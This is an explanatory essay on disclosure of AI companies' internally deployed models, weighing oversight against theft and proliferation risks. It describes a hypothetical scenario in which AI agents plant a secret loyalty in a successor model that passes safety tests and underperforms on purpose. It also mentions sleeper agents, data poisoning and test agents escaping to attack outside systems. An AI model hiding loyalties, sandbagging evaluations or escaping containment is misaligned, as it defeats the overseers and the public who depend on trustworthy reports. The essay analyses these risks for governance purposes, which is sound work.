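# Transparency about internal AI deployment versus security and proliferation concerns

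## What internal deployment is and what outsiders can see of it

An AI model is internally deployed when the company that built it uses it for the company's own work, whether or not the company also sells it. Leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, use their newest models in-house for weeks or months before customers can, and some models may never reach customers. A growing share of this in-house work is building the next model.

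People disagree about how much AI companies should have to reveal about internal deployment. Supporters of disclosure argue that nobody can check a capability they have never heard of, while opponents answer that the same facts would help rival companies, hostile states and criminals to catch up. Much depends on who receives the information, because a fact that is harmless when shared with a board may do harm when printed in a newspaper. An overseer is anyone outside a company's management whose task is to check the company, such as a board of directors, an outside evaluator, a government agency, a legislature or the public.

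### What a new model does inside the company

Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the company can start using them immediately. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, and that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, internally from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and opened it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

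Programming is the best-known part of the work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI writes about 90% of the company's code. A model with the right permissions can also review code, launch training runs and analyse the results. It can write training text and exercises for its successor and grade the successor's answers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's programming agent, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex releases. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the full loop, in which AI builds more capable AI that then builds the next.

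How much the models help is hard to measure. Anthropic reported that staff using Mythos Preview felt about four times as productive on average, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports of about twelve times from staff using later internal models. Both figures are people's impressions of their own speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is stronger evidence because METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, looked at the models Anthropic produced. It found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the change.

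The model a company uses internally differs from the one it sells, even when the weights are the same. Customers get a version that refuses harmful requests and has content filters, and they use it through a metered, logged connection. Employees may get a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. They can rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to other AI systems and let it run code on company servers. According to Kwon and Casper, the company drops restrictions designed for anonymous users because it knows its employees and the model performs better without those restrictions. A faulty public chatbot harms the people who use it, whereas a faulty or sabotaged model with access to the training pipeline can corrupt later models. An employee could also misuse the internal model or help someone steal it.

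Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said at a briefing that companies do run their models with the protections off, but he didn't name a specific case (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). The companies' own statements about two sets of incidents in 2026 partly support his claim. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during a test in which its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its Claude models lacked the monitoring and filters of the public versions when they hacked three companies, also during tests. Because filters would distort a test of raw ability, these statements don't show what protections apply in ordinary work.

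### Two definitions and what each leaves out

Researchers disagree about which of these uses to count as internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it by who can use the system, which must be "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adapts this definition, adding that the exclusivity can be temporary or permanent and that the system can be used in the human resources or legal department as well as in research.

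Charnock and colleagues deliberately depart from this. They count any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's AI research, development or core infrastructure, even if the public can buy the same model.

A coding model like Codex shows how the two definitions differ. While the model is unreleased and debugging a training run, both cover it. Once the company starts selling it, the definition by Stix and colleagues no longer covers it, although its work inside the company and its access to the training run have not changed. If the company gives an unreleased version only to its lawyers for drafting contracts, Stix and colleagues include that version, but Charnock and colleagues do not. Delaney and colleagues offer a compromise that covers every unreleased model, plus released ones whose in-house version has extra capabilities, wider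 access or weaker filters.

| The coding model is... | Stix and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unreleased, debugging a training run | covered | covered | covered |
| on sale, still debugging the training run | left out | covered | covered if the in-house version is stronger, has wider access or has weaker filters |
| unreleased, drafting contracts | covered | left out | covered |

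Stix and colleagues have a partial defence. They count prompts and databases as well as weights as parts of an AI "system", so the in-house set-up of a product could count as a separate system that only the company can use. That works, but it makes coverage depend on an argument about where one system stops and another begins. The gap in the other definition seems worse for anyone worried about unseen capability, because a model that now drafts contracts can later do research, and its weights are just as worth stealing in the meantime. Counting all use by the builder avoids both omissions, but it also includes many small tools that hardly anyone needs to oversee.

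### How far ahead the internal models are

The internal-external gap is the difference in capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, a forum post from November 2026, roughly estimates this gap for Anthropic using a chart of public and internal models from METR's assessment. It compares the chart's two lines day by day from late February to late September and finds that the internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average. Allowing for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn its public model Fable raises the figure to 5.4, and another assumption lowers it to 4.5.

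The points are on the scale of AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI builds the original index from nearly 40 benchmarks. A model scores high if it does well on hard benchmarks, meaning those that capable models fail. The statistical method estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests.

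Five points are easier to interpret as a length of time. The best public models gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale after the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 5 points take a little over four months. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and o3, released the following April, were 4.4 points apart. If Anthropic has since doubled its pace, it may now gain 5 points in about two months. These times are approximate because Anthropic's scale may not match Epoch AI's.

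The estimate may understate the lead. The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it leaves out any earlier use by a small team. The index also compares models without accounting for how heavily people use them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who puts the computing power companies devote to their own AI use at "like 10,000x" what ordinary users get. The figure is loose, but even a far smaller ratio would let a company do things with a model that customers using the same model could not.

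The lead continued after September. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published charts of the company's progress. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, identifies three unreleased models on the charts, from August, September and November. On the charts, the November model is well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released.

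*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and "many" is imprecise, but neither company's reply reads like a denial. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

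In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and released models to grow. Patel argues that release takes filters, interfaces, legal work and extra training for things like slide design, which distract a company from building the next model, and that the revenue from today's model looks small compared with the reward for reaching superintelligence first. Delaney and colleagues add that a company may hesitate to sell a model that speeds up AI research, since its competitors would buy it. They also find that the internal-only period has generally shortened since GPT-4. Shorter delays don't rule out a growing gap, because if progress is twice as fast, a three-month delay covers as much progress as a six-month delay used to.

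### Why release leaves traces and internal use does not

Once a model is on sale, the company no longer controls what people learn about it. Users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors test it against their own. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no such signals. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose, and regulators have no independent way to find out which systems exist, what they can do or what staff use them for.

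Outsiders can get some signal of internal deployment, so "no signals" is slightly too strong. Hugging Face gave the first public sign of the break-in it suffered when it disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent, before it emerged that the attackers were OpenAI models. But an overseer who relies on this kind of signal learns of a model only after it has done damage outside the company developing it.

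Outsiders can also misjudge a company's internal progress from what they can see. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the internal models makes the acceleration clear. Computing power is also a poor guide. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that people tend to overestimate how much computing power the company's training runs need, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, 机器之心 reported.

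The law has largely focused on release, the event outsiders can see. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) traces this focus to products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the consumer and testing before sale makes sense. Kwon and Casper examined the main American and European frameworks of 2025 and found three ways internal models can escape coverage.

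- **Scope.** It is often unclear whether internal use triggers any duty. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, and the line between research and everyday use inside an AI company is blurry. California and New York do cover internal use, with periodic reporting, but neither state defines the "extensive" use that triggers some of the duties.
- **Timing.** Rules that check a model at fixed points suit products with version numbers. Staff can retrain an internal model and connect it to new tools every week, and the rules seldom specify which change calls for a fresh assessment.
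- **Information.** A proposed federal law would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Oversight needs information that only oversight could compel.

The information problem looks the hardest of the three. Legislators can define "extensive" or shorten a reporting interval, but a regulator would still have nothing to compare a company's summary with. A misleading claim about a public model is easier to catch because thousands of users can try the model themselves.

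### What companies keep secret, and how deeply

Besides the weights, companies need to protect algorithmic insights, which are knowledge of how to train and run models more efficiently. This knowledge is in code, documents and people's heads. Cotra values it using "effective compute", the computing power spent on training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A model's capability depends on its effective compute, so a rival that learns a trick that doubles efficiency gains as much as if it had doubled its training hardware. If McCandlish is right that strong models need less computing power than outsiders assume, such tricks probably account for more of Anthropic's lead than outsiders had thought.

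Leaks of weights or insights can lead to proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. A thief who steals the weights has a finished model and can strip out its safety training. Stolen insights help a thief build a model, but that still takes chips, data and skilled people.

None of this requires a company to hide that a model exists. *Deep Secrecy* (2010), a paper on government by the legal scholar David Pozen, distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones. Outsiders know that a shallow secret is being kept and can guess roughly what it is, but they don't suspect that a deep secret exists. Pozen treated depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know the secret, who they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

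Anthropic's "Model 2" is a shallow secret, meaning that outsiders know it exists but not the details. The company's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model better than Claude Mythos 5, its top public model at the time, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). Nobody outside the company could try Model 2, but a journalist could write about it and a legislator could ask what it was for. If Anthropic had left it out of the report and nobody had leaked it, neither would have known to ask. The evidence redacted from METR's assessment was also a shallow secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

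By December 2026 both leading companies had voluntarily moved their newest models into the shallow category. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a chart that included an unreleased model from November. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with a similar chart and noted that companies rarely share such data. The charts give each model's date and score but don't show which tasks it performs or what it is permitted to access, so a company could use a publicly known model for work that outsiders don't suspect.

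## Why undisclosed capability could become unchecked power

The main argument for disclosing internal models is about power. If a company's leaders have AI that is far better than everyone else's at research, hacking and planning, and nobody outside knows, they could use it to gain control over other people before anyone thinks of stopping them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a detailed version in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

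1. Seizing power takes the cooperation of many people, and advanced AI could replace them.
2. A few people inside an AI company or a government may have such AI before anyone else does.
3. The institutions that could restrain those people can do so only if they know what to check.
4. Therefore companies should disclose the capabilities of the models they use internally.

### How well the premises hold

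Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can refuse. AI that did their work while obeying a single person would remove the need to persuade them. Forethought accepts that today's AI can't run an army or a ministry, and limits its claims to future systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, hacking and strategy. A coup might not require replacing everyone, though. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981, because the rest of the army didn't intervene. These examples are less relevant to established democracies, where coups are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The case that AI could replace people who might refuse is stronger inside AI companies. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code,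 so the engineers who might notice a suspicious training run are among the first people whose work AI could take over.

Whether a few insiders would have such AI first depends partly on how far ahead one company gets. Several companies now have models of similar strength, so they can restrain each other. Forethought expects the field to narrow because training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security, and AI may speed up its own development. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A company four months ahead would then lead by roughly the distance between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. By comparison, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. At that pace, a four-month lead is worth eight months at the old one, which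 is a large commercial advantage but probably not enough to overpower a state.

The risk also depends on how many people inside the company can use its best model. Most Anthropic employees can use the company's internal models for now, which is reassuring. Forethought expects access to narrow, because companies will probably restrict dangerous models to fewer employees and AI may replace the researchers who now need them. Executives could exempt themselves from these restrictions by citing productivity or legal risk. They also influence who gets computing power, and models perform better with more of it. Keeping a dangerous model away from most staff is a sensible protection against theft, but it could leave a few executives as the only people who can use it.

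Some checks on power work even when the people applying them don't know what AI can do. A soldier can refuse an illegal order without having heard of any AI model. Forethought recommends precautions that don't require this knowledge either: armies should buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. But general precautions cost money, and politicians are unlikely to insist on them against a threat they don't know about. Institutions that wait for visible wrongdoing may also react too late. Raising a private army has always been slow and conspicuous because it takes many people. If AI can design and manufacture weapons, there may be no staff to notice and report the buildup. The case for disclosure is easier to defend if it claims only that ignorance makes most checks slower and some useless, rather than that no check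 works without knowledge.

The premises support the conclusion only if the information reaches someone willing and able to act on it, and if the benefit of disclosure outweighs the help it gives to thieves and rivals. Disclosure also protects against some dangers better than others.

### Three risk factors and what disclosure does about them

One of the three risk factors Forethought names is AI that is openly loyal to the leader of an institution. Suppose a company builds an AI engineer that follows any legal instruction, after managers reject further ethical limits as bad for productivity. The AI engineer would plant a hidden loyalty in the next model if told to, because doing so may not be illegal. Disclosure helps here because the company has written the loyalty down in a model spec, the document that describes how a model is meant to behave. Outsiders who read it can see whose orders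 come first. Publicity may still fail to prevent such loyalty. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president demands that government AI put presidential orders first, and goes ahead even though officials resign and the press protests.

Another risk factor is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve a particular person or group. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought that putting it into a prominent model unnoticed would take too much technical work. More capable AI could do that work and hide the result better. Whoever plants a secret loyalty won't report it, so a public list of capabilities is little help. Auditors would need access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code, its change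 history and the logs. A sophisticated loyalty may require very specific code, which a reviewer could recognise more easily than the behaviour it produces. Even with this access, auditors whose own AI is much weaker than the company's might miss it.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use AI capable of helping them seize power. Disclosing capabilities helps most directly with this factor. People who learn that a company has a superhuman hacking model can repair their systems, ask who is using the model and demand access for themselves. If they don't know about it, the few who have access can also take them by surprise.

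The risk factors reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to AI that is good at AI research can more easily make a model secretly loyal to them without anyone else being able to detect it. That model can then help the executive fully while deliberately performing worse for everyone else. Disclosing capabilities early therefore gives some indirect protection against secret loyalties, because it draws attention to the people who could create them.

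Forethought asks AI companies to share five kinds of information:

| Subject | What the company should share | With whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | how good its models are at AI research, military research, hacking, strategy and persuasion, including models it uses only internally | the public, where safe |
| Use | who uses the models, for what, and with how much computing power | trusted outsiders for high-stakes work such as AI research, with a redacted version for the public |
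| Model specs | the specs themselves and evidence of how well models follow them | users in every case; for high-stakes work, the full text to several outside parties and a redacted one to the public |
| Safeguards | its protections against AI-enabled coups | the public, where safe |
| Risk assessment | its own analysis of how large the risk of a coup is | the public, in redacted form |

To help prevent coups, Forethought would like all of this to be public, except where publication would threaten national security, enable misuse or give away intellectual property. In those cases it wants the information shared with a significant number of the company's employees, executive branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The auditors should have enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and the redactions are justified.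 Forethought also wants outside evaluators to test a model before the company starts using it internally, in case it is too dangerous to use at all.

The same report also recommends strong information security. This is compatible with disclosure, because developers can tell more people what a model can do while limiting who can copy it, alter it or run it without safeguards. Forethought wants security mainly to stop insiders from planting secret loyalties in models and from using versions that refuse no requests. It considers senior executives the most serious insider threat, so security has to work against them too.

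In practice, this means dividing the work among teams. One writes the model spec, another writes the code that turns a spec into training data, and a third runs the training, so a person confined to one team would struggle to plant a loyalty in the model without help. Colleagues review each other's code, although two of them could still conspire. A company can also make a version of the model that refuses nothing for a particular test and delete it afterwards, rather than keep one permanently. These measures slow people down and the logs can become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives executives two respectable reasons to drop the measures.

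### How an executive could hide a loyalty

Forethought illustrates the three risk factors with a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, the head of a US government AI project. Reeves replaces the project's researchers with AI, has the AI build a hidden loyalty into every later system, and ends up in command of the army's robots. The chief executive of a private company could follow a similar course:

1. The company trains a model that does AI research better than its own staff, and the chief executive keeps this from the board and the government. A report on the capabilities of internal models would alert them now, before anyone has misused the model.
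2. The chief executive obtains a private copy that refuses nothing and keeps no logs, on the grounds that logs could end up in court. If the company had to describe its safeguards and list every exemption, an auditor would see this one.
3. The private copy gets a large share of the company's computing power. The chief executive asks it which officials to win over, how to keep the board calm and how to take control of later models. Reports on who uses the models, for what and with how much computing power would reveal a large project with no team and no stated purpose. Forethought also wants models to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, but the chief executive may have removed this feature from the private copy.
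4. AI agents replace the researchers who train the successor. They follow any instruction that isn't plainly illegal. Someone who read their model spec would notice that it doesn't forbid planting a hidden loyalty.
5. The chief executive orders the agents to make the successor secretly loyal and to ensure that it passes every safety test. Auditors with the training data, code and logs might discover this. Capability reports are no longer reliable, because the successor can do badly on tests on purpose.
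6. The company sells the successor to the government and to defence contractors, who use it to design systems that inherit the loyalty. An honest risk assessment would tell the buyers that one person had controlled the training, and they could refuse to buy. After the sale, the chief executive could order the systems to act at any time.

Warnings get harder to obtain as the plan advances. At the start, many employees know what the model can do, so a false report would require many of them to stay quiet. Once agents have replaced the researchers, the chief executive may be the only person who knows. This is a reason to require disclosure before models are good enough to help with a coup, as Forethought recommends for all of its measures. When it published the report in April 2025, no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. California and New York now require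 periodic reporting on internal use, which might reveal the new model. But if AI research moves fast enough, several later steps could happen between two reports.

The plan could also fail for reasons unrelated to disclosure. An employee might resign and talk, the agents might refuse, or later training might erase the loyalty. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the whole sequence is, so the scenario is more useful for comparing disclosures than for predicting events. It suggests that a company's public statements can alert people early on, but only auditors with deep access could catch a secret loyalty once someone has planted it.

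### Why secrecy is dangerous even with well-meaning leaders

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues against secrecy without assuming that anyone plans a coup. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that the public typically learns of a new AI capability three to nine months after it first exists. GPT-4's six months of internal use fit that range, while Mythos Preview's six weeks fall below it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to want a longer delay because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.

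Kokotajlo thinks that, as a result, a few dozen people will have to work out whether the AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials will decide which warnings to take seriously. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, some physicists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects equally serious disputes about AGI, with more speculation and fewer calculations to settle them. He thinks the group will most likely end up wrongly believing that their superhuman AI has the goals they intended.

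If the AI turns out as intended, the same small group will have unprecedented power. Its members may intend to share it but be tempted not to. Kokotajlo gives the example of leaders who fear they will stand trial for earlier reckless decisions once they give up power, and who ask their AI how to avoid that. He also expects them to involve the president early, because a president who didn't know about the project might listen to a whistleblower and stop it, whereas one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. If he is right, telling only the White House could strengthen the secrecy that disclosure is supposed to end.

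Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would make companies race harder and cut corners on safety. He changed his mind because he now thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can. He also expects the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public is told, and points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This example supports a narrower conclusion than his, that secrecy can fail against a state with good spies while still working against a country's own legislature. A small competitor or a criminal group has no such spies and might learn something from a public report.

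He proposes that once a model reaches a set score on certain benchmarks, the company should post the best results of its internal models. It should also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally, publish its reasons for thinking the models safe, and let employees criticise those reasons without prior approval. He doesn't want companies to publish the weights. He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the models, though he is more confident in his account of the problem than in his proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published charts that include unreleased models, which is close to his first proposal. Neither has given anywhere near ten thousand safety researchers access to its internal models.

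The word "unethical" in Kokotajlo's title raises the question of consent. METR had similarly argued in January 2025 that a company developing dangerous models in secret puts the public at risk without their knowledge or consent. It compared such companies to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take strong precautions long before anyone uses the results. This argument applies even if a company's leaders are honest and competent, because people have some claim to know about the risks they bear. By itself, it supports telling them about the risk, but not necessarily the details of how the model works.

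Incidents in 2026 gave a more ordinary reason for this concern. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a brief from the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) applies the point to that summer's failed experiments, in which models attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were unreleased, so rules about how companies sell AI would not have prevented the attacks. MacCarthy and Beier also cite a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of such incidents.

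The incidents show that a model can harm outsiders while only its developer has access to it, so even someone who finds coups far-fetched has a reason to want internal use regulated. They were accidents, so they aren't evidence that anyone is plotting to take power. Toh also demands more than disclosure, since a safeguard restricts what a company may do as well as what it may hide. Disclosure is still necessary, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on a use it doesn't know about.

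### Claude Mythos Preview: publicly known, available to few

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of the argument because the public knew it existed but very few people could use it. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Anthropic had never published a model card without making the model commercially available. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the restriction was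 reasonable.

After the model card was published, Anthropic and its chosen partners still had exclusive use of the model. Someone who read all 244 pages knew that the model could break into widely used software, but couldn't use it to inspect a hospital's systems or to test Anthropic's claims. If exclusive access is the danger, a detailed model card does little to reduce it.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that knowing about a model lets people demand access to it or limits on it, which they couldn't otherwise do. Events in the following months provide some evidence for both parts of this reply.

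Access did widen. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A week later the company released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as the same underlying model with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker one. Mythos 5, a version with some of those safeguards lifted, remained limited to selected users. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company introduced three levels of access to advanced hacking abilities in October, and security teams can apply for them.

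It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to outside demand. Anthropic had said from the start that wider access would depend on better safeguards. It also said conversations with industry and governments had shaped the expansion. Those conversations could not have happened if the model had stayed secret.

Sharing the model also reduced the advantage of having it. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Once they repair a flaw, nobody can exploit it, not even an insider at Anthropic. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck. Still, sharing the model with partners first resembles Forethought's advice to use powerful hacking abilities to secure critical systems before releasing those abilities widely.

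On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the order didn't require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, a weakness it considered minor. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and said this order didn't meet that standard. The government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations.

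The order shows that a government can restrict even a company's own staff once it knows which model to name. It is weaker evidence about internal models, since the apparent trigger was a flaw in a publicly available product. The order also made access more exclusive, because while in force it left Anthropic's customers with neither model but did not stop the company's American employees from using both. Officials worried about foreign adversaries will tend to ask for this kind of limit, whereas someone worried about a coup would ask for limits on the company's own use, or for its overseers to have access.

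Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's partners because attacks on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The project wasn't designed for oversight, although Anthropic promised to include safety testers later. Its two hundred organisations scan their own code, so they can't tell whether an Anthropic executive is misusing the model. By contrast, Forethought recommends that a company that doesn't make general skills such as strategy and persuasion public should give its board, many of its employees, auditors and legislators from several parties the same access that its executives have. If the company refuses, Forethought says those people should at least be able to monitor how others use the model.

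Exclusive access to any one ability may not last long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. But the leading company can stay ahead by building the next model. Anthropic's internal model from November scores well above the public Fable 5.2. The newest Mythos version, Mythos 5.2, is still only for vetted organisations, but *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, so even those organisations are behind Anthropic's own staff. Because Anthropic has disclosed that the November model exists, outsiders can at least ask for access to it or limits on it.

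## What disclosure could give to rivals, adversaries and criminals

When Anthropic disclosed its November model, its competitors learned of the model too, and so did any government that might like to steal it. People who oppose disclosure on security grounds worry about what readers like these could do with the information. Their objection combines five claims, and each harm needs different information:

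1. Disclosure may help someone steal a model's weights. For this, a company would have to reveal where it keeps copies, who can reach them or which defences are weak. News that a strong model exists may also make thieves try harder.
2. Disclosure may reveal algorithmic insights, which let a rival get more out of its own chips. This takes a description of the method, such as code, a training recipe or a telling detail about the data.
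3. Disclosure may show rivals that a line of research works, so that they stop spending money on dead ends. A good result is enough if it comes with a hint about what produced it.
4. Disclosure may make rivals race harder and skip safety work. A score and a date could do this by showing a rival that it is behind.
5. Disclosure may expose weaknesses in safeguards. Criminals would need specifics, such as a prompt that gets past a filter or a kind of activity that the company's monitoring misses.

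The risks of stolen weights, leaked methods and exposed weaknesses depend mostly on technical details that a report on capabilities can leave out. The risk of tipping off or provoking a rival is harder to avoid, because learning that the capability exists may be enough to do either.

### Stealing or sabotaging an internal model

Models are already months old by the time they are released. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary on unreleased models, argues that a country trying to catch up with the leaders would have to steal models straight after training. The theft would save it the cost of a training run, close to a billion dollars, and get around the export controls on American chips. If the stolen model could automate AI research, China could combine it with stronger energy infrastructure and a willingness to build at scale, and might overtake the United States.

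Saboteurs would break in the same way as thieves, but would alter the model instead of copying it. They would probably do this during development, when staff are still changing the model often. In a 2023 experiment, researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data.

Known security failures didn't depend on public reports about capabilities. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese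 companies.

A chart of unreleased models could still help a spy agency decide which company to attack first, but probably only a little, because an agency capable of stealing weights can make a good guess from the products on sale. The xAI leak is a bigger problem for supporters of disclosure, because the person responsible worked for the government. Every overseer who can log in to a company's systems is another person who can leak that access. This is a reason to be careful about giving overseers access, but a weaker reason to withhold written information from them.

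### Why algorithmic insights are harder to contain than weights

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts in AI and security for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND on how companies could protect their methods from theft. A company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but not the ideas that current and former staff remember.

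Some of the most valuable ideas are short. Workshop participants thought the attention mechanism, the central idea of the "transformer" design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. They list 44 attack methods, six of them specific to insights, such as steering an employee into revealing something in conversation. The experts considered several methods feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, including tricking staff and using exposed passwords.

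A thief can use a stolen insight to improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. A company that had stolen this technique before its publication could have improved every language model it built afterwards. A criminal group without the chips, data and engineers to use a training method can do little except sell it.

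RAND bases its estimate of the value of insights on language models released between 2012 and 2023. Over that period, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which RAND rounds to three. A rival using last year's methods therefore needs about three times as much computing power as the leader for the same result, and one using methods from two years ago needs about nine times as much.

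| How far behind the rival's methods are | Computing power needed for the same result | Cost if the leader spends $100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | $140 million |
| 1 year | 3 times | $300 million |
| 2 years | 9 times | $900 million |

If everything the leader knew leaked, the rival two years behind would pay $100 million instead of $900 million. A company that can't buy enough chips at any price would gain even more, because it could train a model it couldn't train before.

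Most leaks would be worth much less than this, since a leak usually reveals one method rather than two years of them. Rivals also make their own discoveries. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power, partly through its own innovations and partly by training on the outputs of reasoning models. The threefold rate is also an average over a period ending in 2023, and methods may now be improving faster or slower.

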